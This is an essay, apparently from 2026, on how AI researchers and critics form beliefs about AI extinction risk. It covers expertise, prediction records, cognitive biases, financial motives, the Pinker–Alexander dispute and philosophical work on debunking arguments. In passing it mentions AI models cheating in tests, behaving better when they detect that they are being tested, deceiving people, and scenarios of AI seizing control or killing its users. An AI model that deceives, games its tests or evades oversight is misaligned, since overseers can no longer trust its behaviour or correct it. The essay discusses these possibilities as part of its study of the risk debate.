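Hinton was 75 and a vice president at Google when he left in May 2023, partly because of his age and partly because his view of AI had changed. Fortune (2023) reports that he told MIT Technology Review he had abruptly changed his mind about whether AI systems would become smarter than people. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. According to Brown, he was now struck that models such as GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a brain and yet held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any person.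 He was also struck that when one copy of a model learns something, all the copies running on other machines can have it, whereas a physicist has to spend years teaching what she knows about quantum mechanics.

Bengio took longer to change his mind. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalls that for most of his career his results seemed so far from human abilities that he gave little thought to how people might misuse them or to the possibility of losing control. TIME reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and now thought it would probably take between five and twenty years. He did not welcome this conclusion, and says in his *FAQ on Catastrophic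 AI Risks* that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

These cases are good evidence that a person can come to fear AI without first joining a community that fears it, but weaker evidence about the size of the danger. Both men learned from the new models that machines might overtake people soon. The further step from being overtaken to being killed rests on arguments published long before 2022. Bengio had been interested in the topic for about a decade, so he must have had some familiarity with them.

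There were thousands of senior AI researchers in 2023, and journalists wrote about the ones who had switched sides. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same systems and thought the fear of extinction was ridiculous. To learn much from conversions, someone would have to follow a large group of researchers from before ChatGPT and count how many moved in each direction, including those who quietly became less worried.

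### Where experience can be trusted

Some kinds of experience produce knowledge and others produce only confidence. One of Alexander's readers compared an airline pilot with a professional stock-picker. Both know far more than their customers, but the pilot lands the plane nearly every time, and the stock-picker does no better than chance.

Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist known for showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying people whose intuition is excellent. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly didn't. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concludes that experience produces reliable intuition only where the environment is regular enough to offer dependable clues and people can learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

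Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Researchers found that some of them could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first the nurses could not say how. Interviews about particular babies revealed the clues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs doctors look for in adults. Long-range political forecasting meets neither. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly trained experts predicted distant political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein point out that the twentieth century would have gone very differently if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, but nobody can say how.

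Studying how models behave in tests is the part of AI risk research most like the nurses' situation. A researcher can change how she trains a model, test it again that evening, and repeat this hundreds of times, so she should learn what makes models cheat. But the next generation of models may behave differently, and a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere.

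Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often felt sure that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A safety researcher faces a milder version of this risk if she designs tests to provoke bad behavior, sees plenty of it, and forgets how much provocation it took.

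Forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year meet the conditions fairly well. Forecasters learn the answers within months and get many of them, and progress has been regular enough for trends to help, though sudden jumps do occur. People who follow the field closely have a real chance to get good at these forecasts, and their scores can be used to check whether they have.

Extinction by 2100 fails both tests, and Hinton doesn't claim otherwise. Wood (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton said experts are guessing at the odds. He told the BBC the same month that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but that the risk was extremely hard to estimate because people have never made anything that might be smarter than themselves.

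Kahneman and Klein say people have "fractionated expertise" when they are skilled at one part of a job but not at a closely related part. Auditors, for example, may be very good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at noticing fraud. Experts often can't tell where their skill ends, because a baseless intuition feels just like a sound one. So a researcher who has correctly predicted that the next three models would cheat may feel equally sure about extinction, and her listeners may trust her on both. Kahneman and Klein add that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. Reading forty versions of the same argument can therefore make someone more confident without giving them more evidence.

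These conditions apply to intuition, but people don't need intuition to judge everything, as the asteroid estimates show. Although AI risk has no theory as good as the one behind those estimates, an outsider still has good reason to defer to people immersed in the subject on premises that people can check. She should be slower to defer on the later steps, where she has to judge the reasoning herself. She shouldn't give special trust to her own feeling that humanity will cope somehow either, since she has never had feedback on it.

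### Hits and misses

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Hinton answered the next month that rogue AI agents that learn to talk to one another had until recently been dismissed as science fiction, "and it's all happened". Neither man had counted how many of the predictions had come true. Both remarks appear in *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026).

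Hinton's most famous failed prediction is very well remembered. This counts against the skeptics' claim that people who issue warnings for twenty years come to look prophetic because everyone remembers the ones that came true and forgets the rest. In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. American radiologists were still employed in 2025, when they earned an average of $571,000 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

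Even this failed prediction is hard to judge. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*, Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the prediction from the advice Hinton attached to it. Someone could believe software would soon read scans better than radiologists and still think it foolish to stop training radiologists, who do much else.

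Failed predictions are easier to forget when people disagree about whether they failed. In 2002 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculator, and kills the person who asked. Today's models usually understand what a person wants from a math problem, and skeptics count this against the theory. Defenders reply that the danger was always that a machine would understand us and not care. Both readings are possible because nobody specified in advance what would count as a failure.

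A fair count would therefore start with all the dated, written predictions that a chosen group made before anyone knew the answers. If scorers start from what happened and search old papers for someone who foresaw it, they will always find someone. The scorers should decide what counts as a hit without knowing who made the prediction. They also need skeptics' forecasts on the same questions, because otherwise people immersed in the subject will get credit for predicting things that everyone expected.

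Suppose worried researchers made twenty such predictions and gave each a 70% chance of coming true, while skeptics gave each 20%. The researchers would expect fourteen to come true and the skeptics four. If nine did, and the outcomes were independent, the result would favor the researchers by odds of only about 1.6 to 1, even though a list of nine successful warnings would look impressive.

The scorers would also have to allow for outcomes that are not independent, as is often the case. The cheating and the seizure of control described above both draw on the incidents of a single summer, so they should count as less than two separate successes. Predictions also have to be definite enough to be proved wrong. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible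 loss of control in the very near term". If nothing of the kind has happened by 2030, a scorer will need to know what probability "meaningful" meant and what period "the very near term" covered.

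## The case that motives pull both ways

People who take the third position object when only those worried about existential risk are asked where their beliefs came from. The people who build AI have salaries and reputations that depend on the work going ahead, so on this view the beliefs of people who aren't worried need at least as much explanation.

Selection can also favor people who are less worried. Suppose ten companies honestly estimate the chance that a new kind of AI system will cause a disaster. Their estimates run from 1% to 25%, and each will build the system only if its own estimate is below 2%. If only one company's estimate is that low, it will go ahead even though the other nine think the system is too dangerous. The builders will then be the least worried of the ten, and a reporter who asks them about the risk will hear an unusually low estimate.

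### Biases that lower concern and biases that raise it

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, examined how errors of judgment well known in psychology might affect estimates of the risk of a worldwide disaster. Several would make people too calm. For example, people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, and nobody remembers an extinction. Those who live on flood plains often refuse heavily subsidized flood insurance, and seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams add to the problem by stopping the small floods. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, so the rare large flood does enough damage to raise the average yearly loss. The staff of an AI company that promptly fixes every small failure may feel safe for a similar reason.

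People also see past disasters as more predictable than they were. In an experiment based on a real lawsuit, one group read what a city had known when it decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge. In that group, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to justify precautions. A second group also learned that a flood had happened, and 57% thought it had been likely enough to make the city negligent. Telling a third group to avoid hindsight made no difference. People who think past disasters were easy to foresee will probably expect to foresee the next one.

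People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will go wrong. If seven independent things each have a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one will is about 52%. Yudkowsky points out that humanity could go extinct in the next century by any of several routes, including some nobody has thought of, so people are likely to underestimate the total risk.

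Other errors would make people too worried. Adding a detail to a story makes it less probable but often more believable. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave significantly higher figures for the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. A step-by-step story of how an AI takes over a particular company and then a particular army could easily have the same effect. People also overestimate the rare causes of death that newspapers often report. In one study, they wrongly thought that murder killed more people than diabetes.

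Detail can also give people false reassurance. If someone says AI is safe because of five safeguards, all of which have to work, the list sounds thorough. But if each has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all five work is only 59%.

Some people are calm about existential risk for reasons that have little to do with its probability. Yudkowsky observes that people who would never dream of hurting a child will hear about a threat to the whole species and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

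The number of biases listed on each side doesn't show which side is stronger. Anyone who draws up such a list chooses what goes on it, and Yudkowsky was already worried when he wrote the chapter. The experiments dealt with floods, diplomacy and causes of death, so they are weak evidence of how large each effect would be for extinction. Some errors also work in both directions. For example, judging risks by how easily examples come to mind makes murder seem common and extinction seem remote.

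*Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, an excerpt cut from a research agenda, gives a practical reason to focus on biases that lower concern. Overestimating the risk could deprive humanity of the technology's benefits, but AI researchers at the time were well funded and generally optimistic, so overestimation did not seem to be holding AI back. This is an argument about what to work on, and it doesn't show which side was mistaken. It is also weaker now that the heads of several leading AI companies say they want ways to slow development.

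### How small biases add up

Seth Herd studied the brain basis of cognitive biases for an American intelligence research program before turning to AI safety. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, he suggests motives on both sides. Some people may want to look forward to a bright future, while others may be attached to a theory or a group, or like to think of themselves as farsighted and willing to face doom. Herd says he doesn't know where the truth lies. He also admits that motivated reasoning delayed the essay, because he was afraid of writing it badly and putting people off the subject.

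He mainly argues that biases that look small in the laboratory compound in real thinking. In the studies he reviews, people often rate evidence that suits them about 8% to 16% more highly than evidence that doesn't, choose to read nearly twice as much of it, and in some studies remember it about 10% better. Two people might each put a risk at 50% if they weighed everything fairly. If each of these biases shifts their odds by the amount measured, the one who leans toward worry ends up at about 70% and the one who leans toward calm at about 30%.

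The multiplication is very rough, because a reader who thinks an article is 12% better than it is doesn't necessarily shift her odds by 12%. The participants were mostly students and paid online survey respondents. An expert who already knows both sides' main arguments has less room to choose what to read. Some of the difference may not come from motives, because people who start with different beliefs or trust different sources can weigh the same evidence differently.

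Knowledge doesn't seem to protect people much from motivated reasoning. Herd cites an experiment by Taber and Lodge, who told people to set their feelings aside while judging political arguments. Those with the strongest beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer on the arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to criticize them. People who have spent years on either side of the AI debate have had long practice at criticizing opposing arguments.

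### A researcher's own account

Bengio has described his own experience of the pull toward calm. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never told the BBC or anyone else that he felt this way, and that August he wrote an essay to explain what he had been struggling with. He also wanted to understand why leading AI researchers, who are generally rational and share the same humanist values, disagree so strongly about extinction.

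In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions* he recalls that, until about a decade earlier, his research was a pure and beautiful pursuit of knowledge that had little to do with society. He now thinks he was shortsighted to ignore the harm that people could do with it. He told TIME that the change was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb".

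A researcher has reasons to put off finding that out. If he takes the danger seriously, he may have to regret his best papers, wonder what he has trained his students to do, and tell his friends that their work is dangerous too. Bengio's account is good evidence that this discomfort exists, but it is less useful for judging how much the discomfort affected him, because he wrote it after changing his mind, and people who change their minds often remember their old opinion as blindness. His stated reason for ignoring the danger, that AI was nowhere near human ability, was also sensible for most of his career. Someone with no stake in the field could have ignored the danger in 2005 for the same reason.

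### Measuring the effect of an employer

People seldom admit that their motives bias their judgment, so some researchers have looked for this bias by asking people with similar training but different employers about the same evidence.

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, asked American toxicologists, who study how chemicals harm living things and rely heavily on animal tests, whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes us reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) gives the results by employer and compares them with a 1993 survey of Canadian toxicologists, which also asked more generally whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

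| Percentage who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 22 | 48.9 | 52.7 |
| Canada: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 42.1 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Canada: animals' reactions predict humans' | 68.2 | 71.7 | 68.4 |

Industry toxicologists hardly differed from their colleagues on whether animal tests are valid in general. In the American survey they were even somewhat more confident, according to a shortened version of the 1992 paper by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic. They became more doubtful than the others only when the test had found cancer, which suggests that they didn't simply distrust animal tests. The Canadian public moved the opposite way, from about 60% agreement with the general statement to 82% once it mentioned cancer.

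Slovic and colleagues warn that these differences are hard to interpret. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, and they differed in experience as well as employer. Those in industry had more experience with human subjects, while academics worked more with animals. The industry toxicologists may have learned something about the limits of animal cancer tests that the academics had not, and the survey can't show which group was right.

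Later research did show who was right about passive smoking. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, compared reviewers' conclusions with who they worked for. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that they found 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995, of which 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. That was the conclusion of 29 of the 31 reviews (94%) by people with ties to the tobacco industry and 10 of the other 75 (13%).

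The 29 were wrong. *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2015) drew on 16 analyses covering about 450 studies and found that passive smoking significantly raises the risk of eleven diseases or health problems. It found no significant link for eight others, so a reviewer who wanted to reassure people could have honestly cited some evidence.

These figures don't show that money changed anyone's mind, since a tobacco company can also look for scientists who already agree with it. Which of these happened hardly matters to a reader deciding how far to trust a review.

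The toxicologists' two questions would transfer to AI fairly easily, although nobody can check estimates of extinction this way. A surveyor could ask people at AI companies, universities and safety groups whether a model's behavior in a laboratory test is a good guide to its behavior in ordinary use. The surveyor would then ask again, adding that the test had caught the model deceiving someone. If company staff lost confidence in the test, they would resemble the industry toxicologists, and if safety researchers gained confidence in it, they would resemble the Canadian public. A third version should say that the model had passed the test. Worried people might then answer that the model had detected that it was being tested, and sometimes they would be right. The survey would therefore show whether people's standards of evidence change with the result, but it couldn't prove bias by itself.

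### The quarrel over money

In the autumn of 2026, people argued about motives mostly in terms of money. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Ball quotes him as saying that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Chivers reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible lab. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. Within three weeks, Coxon's posts had over 170 million views.

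Critics replied that such warnings serve the companies. Alexander describes three versions of this charge. The warnings might be advertising, because a system capable of killing everyone must also be capable of running a customer's office. They might distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as plagiarism. Or they might be a bid for regulatory capture, in which large companies win rules that keep out smaller rivals.

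Alexander says the last version is the most popular, and the incentive behind it is real. If a law requires a $10 million safety review, a company with $10 billion in revenue will barely notice, but a company with $10 million in revenue will probably close. Critics can also ask why people who fear for humanity are spending so much to win the market.

Alexander thinks all three stories are clearly false. He points to worried academics and the leaders' early warnings, and adds that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". That last argument is evidence against a deliberate plan, though companies do sometimes make foolish plans. It isn't evidence against motivated reasoning, which needs no plan. The industry toxicologists, for example, didn't need to conspire to agree that animal cancer tests were unreliable.

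Ball's version of the charge doesn't require deliberate deception either. He thinks the technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men building things that nobody else can understand, and that they now seem to believe it. If he is right, they may be sincere when they say their work could end the world, because the danger would confirm their belief in their own brilliance.

### Do independent people agree?

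Many people outside the companies share the worry, including a large share of the academics in the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, which suggests that company pay isn't its only source. He also lists people who have left, such as Paul Christiano, who quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Hinton is a weaker example than Alexander suggests, because he changed his mind while still working for Google, but Google had no obvious interest in his doing so.

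Alexander goes further and says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have left or never worked at one. This may be true, but his evidence is a survey of mostly academic researchers and a list of names. Showing it would require asking each group the same question, as Kraus and colleagues did. Former employees who speak out also don't represent everyone who left, because people who leave for unrelated reasons, such as a long commute, don't usually post about it.

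People who are independent of the AI companies can still depend on someone else. A safety nonprofit has donors, and it would have trouble justifying its next grant application if it decided that the risk was tiny. Social ties can also influence judgment. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, observes that effective altruists, rationalists (a community devoted to reasoning better) and longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future) turn up everywhere among both the people developing AI and the people sounding the alarm. When people learned to worry in the same social circle, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately, whoever pays them.

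### Did the view come before the job?

A job can't create a belief that someone held before taking it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei debated strategy with Yudkowsky and others worried about AI in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

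This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fear to sell a product. But the 2013 date applies only to his belief that AI is dangerous. Coxon was complaining about the belief that a responsible company ought to build the technology before others do, which is the belief that justifies having the company. A person can become frightened for good reasons and still engage in motivated reasoning about what to do next.

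A job can also sustain a belief that it didn't create. Someone who joined a safety team in 2017 because he was worried may have had good reason to be. If those reasons weaken, he still has a financial and professional motive to stay worried. People who were worried before they had the job may also have been influenced by worried friends.

The same test partly supports the unworried. Alexander notes that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. LeCun was calling the fear of extinction ridiculous before he ran it, though he was already working for Meta.

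### Does the view cost its holder money?

Some people who warn about AI have risked or given up a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone. Coxon probably gave up millions. It would be silly to say that either man warned about AI to get rich.

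A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be badly wrong. Some have given all they owned to prophets who wrongly predicted when the world would end. The sacrifice is also smaller for someone who believes in the danger. If Kokotajlo had planned to spend the $2 million only after the danger had passed, it would be worth about $400,000 to him by his own estimate, because he thinks there is only a one in five chance that anyone will be around to spend it.

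People can also give up money and gain something else. A researcher who resigns on principle may win the admiration of everyone whose opinion he cares about, which some people value more than shares. Coxon could reasonably have expected his worried friends to approve, though he couldn't have counted on an audience of millions. To rule out that motive, we would need people who lost their friends as well as their money because of their worry.

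It is harder to find people who gave something up because they thought the risk was small. An AI engineer who stops worrying usually keeps his salary. The closest case is a safety researcher who resigns after deciding that the risk is small, and reporters are much less likely to cover his resignation.

### Money behind the backlash

The people who accuse those worried about AI of being motivated by money have financial backers too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the attacks into nine kinds, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the political left. Every kind became more frequent immediately after Coxon resigned. Much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the AI industry, to political groups working on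 its behalf, or to the White House. These included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of those groups. Around the same time, President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

Johnston grants that many safety groups are also well funded and deserve skepticism, but says the accusation applies equally to the accusers. His evidence is stronger on who spread the attacks than on why they did it. He searched for hostile posts but didn't count comparable posts from the worried side. We would also expect a burst of criticism after a famous resignation if the critics were sincere, since they had just seen an opinion they thought foolish reach millions of people. An investor may have put money into AI because he thinks the technology is safe.

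The test of independence also applies to people who dismiss the risk. Johnston found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few on the left who regard safety fears as industry hype. Apparently no one pays these people to dismiss the risk, so looking for a sponsor won't explain why they do it.

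## The case for judging arguments and not motives

People who take the fourth position want everyone to stop asking who pays whom. They think an argument about extinction is good or bad regardless of who makes it, so the useful response is to look for mistakes in it. The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander in autumn 2026 helps their case, because both writers care a great deal about reasoning well and still spent part of it on manners and honor.

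The dispute began on X on September 20, when Alexander told Pinker he had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. Alexander also listed what he thought Pinker had said, or helped others to say, about people who fear AI: that they are scared only because they are male, that nobody can trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles", that their fears are insensitive to people who worry about the harm AI may do soon, and that they are paranoid and everyone should laugh them out of the room. The list leaves out money, which Alexander dealt with separately.

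Six days later, Pinker declined the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He thought such events reward put-downs and depend on who happens to be in the audience, and he suggested that bets should be about predictions people can verify. He apologized for any offense but denied the charge, writing that he had never criticized Alexander or publicly disagreed with him, let alone called him names. He still thought most stories of AI doom were preposterous, including the one in which a machine built to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material, but he said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

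Alexander also objected to what Pinker had said about worried people as a group, and to other people's remarks that Pinker had spread. Pinker replied that his main contribution had been arguments for thinking AI less dangerous than the worried suppose, and he listed four. That may be true, but he could still have passed on some insults. An older statement of his shows how easily criticism of an idea turns into criticism of the people who hold it. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the people who discuss AI's threat to humanity share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit was to start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another. Readers can check that complaint, unlike the remark about membership, by looking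 at the steps.

Alexander replied on October 6. He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth and said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing was dishonorable. He promised to answer Pinker's four arguments about AI first and impugn his honor afterward. Pinker's first argument was that intelligence isn't a quantity that can be turned up indefinitely. He said any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that he needed to claim only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings.

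He also brought up Pinker's record. In 2022, language models sometimes failed to say how many trophies were on a table after someone added a third to the first two. Alexander had said that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker had guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

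In his reply of November 23, Pinker brought up Alexander's record in return. He began with "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander had helped write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker noted that 2027, the forecasters' single most likely date at publication, was now about six weeks away, though he granted that their median dates were later. He added that Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three, are higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

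In their long pieces, Alexander and Pinker disagreed mostly about AI. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a satire in which Rand judges the two men. She awards or withholds nearly all her points on questions about machines and policy, such as whether a machine can want anything and whether it matters that AI relies on chips and electricity that people make. Pinker thinks this reliance protects us, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. Rand complains that both men agree AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and that the public has little idea what the quarrel is about because it sees only "a frightened man and a calm man". The complaint is fair, because a reader who follows the quarrel for the insults will learn very little about AI.

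The trophies and the 2027 date are evidence of how often the other man has been right, which both men evidently thought mattered. They don't fit neatly under either arguments or motives, because they don't show whether AI will kill anyone or explain why he believes what he does.

### Bulverism

The first item on Alexander's list, that people fear AI because they are male, is almost the same as a joke by C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer. In an essay from the 1940s, Lewis invented a character named Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he says so because he is a man. Bulver realizes that he can win every argument without refuting anything, by assuming that his opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be wrong. Lewis called this Bulverism, and held that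 you have to show that someone is wrong before you explain how they came to be wrong.

Suppose, Lewis wrote, that he does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance, but a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend can't check the balance by studying Lewis's character. He has to do the sum himself. Wishful thinking matters only if the total is wrong, in which case it may explain the mistake.

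Philosophers call the more general error the genetic fallacy, which is treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed off and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but chemists accept the ring because experiments support it. Similarly, a person may fear AI because of films he watched as a boy, and AI may still be dangerous.

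If Bulver's mother had said that a man worries about AI because he is a man, the evidence would also have been against her. James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported in 1994 that white men in an American survey rated hazards as less serious than women and other men did. If being male affects a man's view of AI at all, we might expect it to make him less worried.

Alexander kept to Lewis's order, at least on the question of intelligence. He told Pinker that he was "just being stubborn" only after arguing that Pinker's predictions had failed. Eight years earlier, a blogger had asked Pinker to give the arguments for AI safety similar treatment. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) grants that people have made many mistaken predictions about the future, but denies that this justifies dismissing every such worry. It also says there is a careful case for AI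 safety that does not depend on cognitive biases and treats the probability of disaster as small. Calling money spent on AI safety wasted begs the question, because the money is wasted only if the risk isn't serious.

Lewis's example of his bank balance suits his purpose because anyone with the papers can redo the sum. If a fire had destroyed the papers and Lewis had only a feeling that he was well off, the friend would reasonably ask whether Lewis usually thinks he has more money than he does. Much of the argument over extinction resembles the second situation. People can inspect each other's premises, but at some point they have to judge how plausible a step is, and they can't check that judgment by calculation.

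### When the origin of a belief matters

A debunking argument is an argument that someone should be less confident in a belief because of how they came to hold it. Several philosophers have tried to say when it is reasonable to lower one's confidence for this reason.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains and justifies his belief, since Owen is usually a boy's name. Likewise, a worried engineer may believe that AI systems deceive people because she has watched them do it at work, so someone who tells her "you just believe that because you work there" is describing her evidence.

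Other explanations of a belief don't also justify it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where people accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Most people at Harvard rejected it, and Cohen was fairly sure that he would have too if he had gone there. White doubts that discoveries like this by themselves give much reason to question a belief. Cohen already knew that clever people at Harvard had heard the same arguments and disagreed, and that was what should have bothered him. On White's view, a belief's history gives us reason to doubt it only when we learn something further from it, such as that equally able people disagree or that the belief came from an unreliable process.

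Disagreement can't be the only reason to doubt a belief. If everyone in a town believes the well water is safe because of one old pamphlet, and they discover that its author chose his claims by drawing slips from a hat, they should all be less sure, even though none of them disagree. White can reply that the author's method is evidence that the pamphlet is unreliable. Then we need to know how much evidence of unreliability is enough to justify doubt.

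Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, starts from the familiar accusation that you believe something only because you are a liberal, a Christian, an American or a woman. She argues that people should lower their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that does not rely on the belief in question. They need not lower it merely because they lack independent reason to think they are right. Requiring that would undermine nearly everything we believe, since nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them.

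Suppose a safety researcher took up the subject because of an inspiring teacher. Under Vavova's principle, she can keep her opinion if that is all she knows, but she should become less confident if she learns that the teacher had inspired earlier students to expect disasters that never came.

The principle has trouble with influences nobody knows anything about. Suppose a woman wakes up convinced that a distant planet has rings, and learns that a device of unknown design put the belief there. She doesn't know whether the device plants true or false beliefs, so she seems to have no good reason to think she is mistaken. But she would be foolish to keep believing in the rings. Vavova might answer that beliefs with an arbitrary source are usually false, which is itself a reason to think she is mistaken. People would then have to agree on which sources are arbitrary, and they disagree about whether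 spending five years in a safety group is more like being exposed to the device or attending medical school.

David Christensen has written about higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is rather than about the question itself. In one of his examples, he volunteers for an experiment and is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not fierce. He concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then he learns that the experimenters have given him a drug that makes people bad at such puzzles without changing how confident they are. Christensen thinks he should now be less sure of his answer, even if the drug did not affect him and his logic was flawless.

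Lewis's advice to redo the sum would not help him, because he would redo the puzzle with the same drugged brain, and a wrong answer would look right again. Christensen concludes that a person has to judge his own reliability without using the reasoning under suspicion, and accepts the awkward consequence that someone who has found a valid proof may have to act as though he had not. Christensen's argument is the best reply to people who think motives are irrelevant. If a researcher hears that her surroundings may have distorted her judgment, and she rereads the arguments and finds them as convincing as ever, she still has not learned whether the warning was correct.

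But some errors are so obvious that this rule has little effect. If two friends split a restaurant bill and one says each owes more than the whole bill, the other need not move halfway toward that figure, even if her friend is usually good at arithmetic. Christensen's explanation is that she knows she isn't joking or drunk, but can't be as sure about her friend. People who find AI extinction preposterous seem to regard it in roughly this way. That is hard to justify when so many AI researchers take the danger seriously and are presumably serious and sober. True claims can also seem absurd, as continental drift once did to geologists.

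The volunteer in Christensen's example knows what the drug does because the experimenters have tested it. Nobody has tested how immersion in existential risk affects judgment in that way, so a researcher can't simply apply Christensen's conclusion to herself.

People usually debunk their opponents' beliefs rather than their own. When two people disagree, one of them can hold on to his opinion by deciding that the other is biased. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), Nathan Ballantyne argues that this is reasonable only if he has some ground for thinking that he is not just as biased himself. Introspection is unlikely to provide that ground, since people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. So if a skeptic reads about groupthink and thinks only of safety researchers, he probably hasn't checked his own side carefully enough.

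A person can sometimes find grounds for discounting other people's conclusions without examining his own bias. A doctor with no ties to the tobacco industry could discount its reviewers on passive smoking because their conclusions differed so sharply from other reviewers', without claiming to be unusually fair-minded. In the AI dispute, nearly everyone who has written much has a tie of some kind, and nobody has made a similar comparison.

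In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too low is biased, even though it has no motives. The definition may be a little too broad. A student who always forgets to carry the one departs systematically from the rules of addition, but most of us would call him bad at arithmetic rather than biased.

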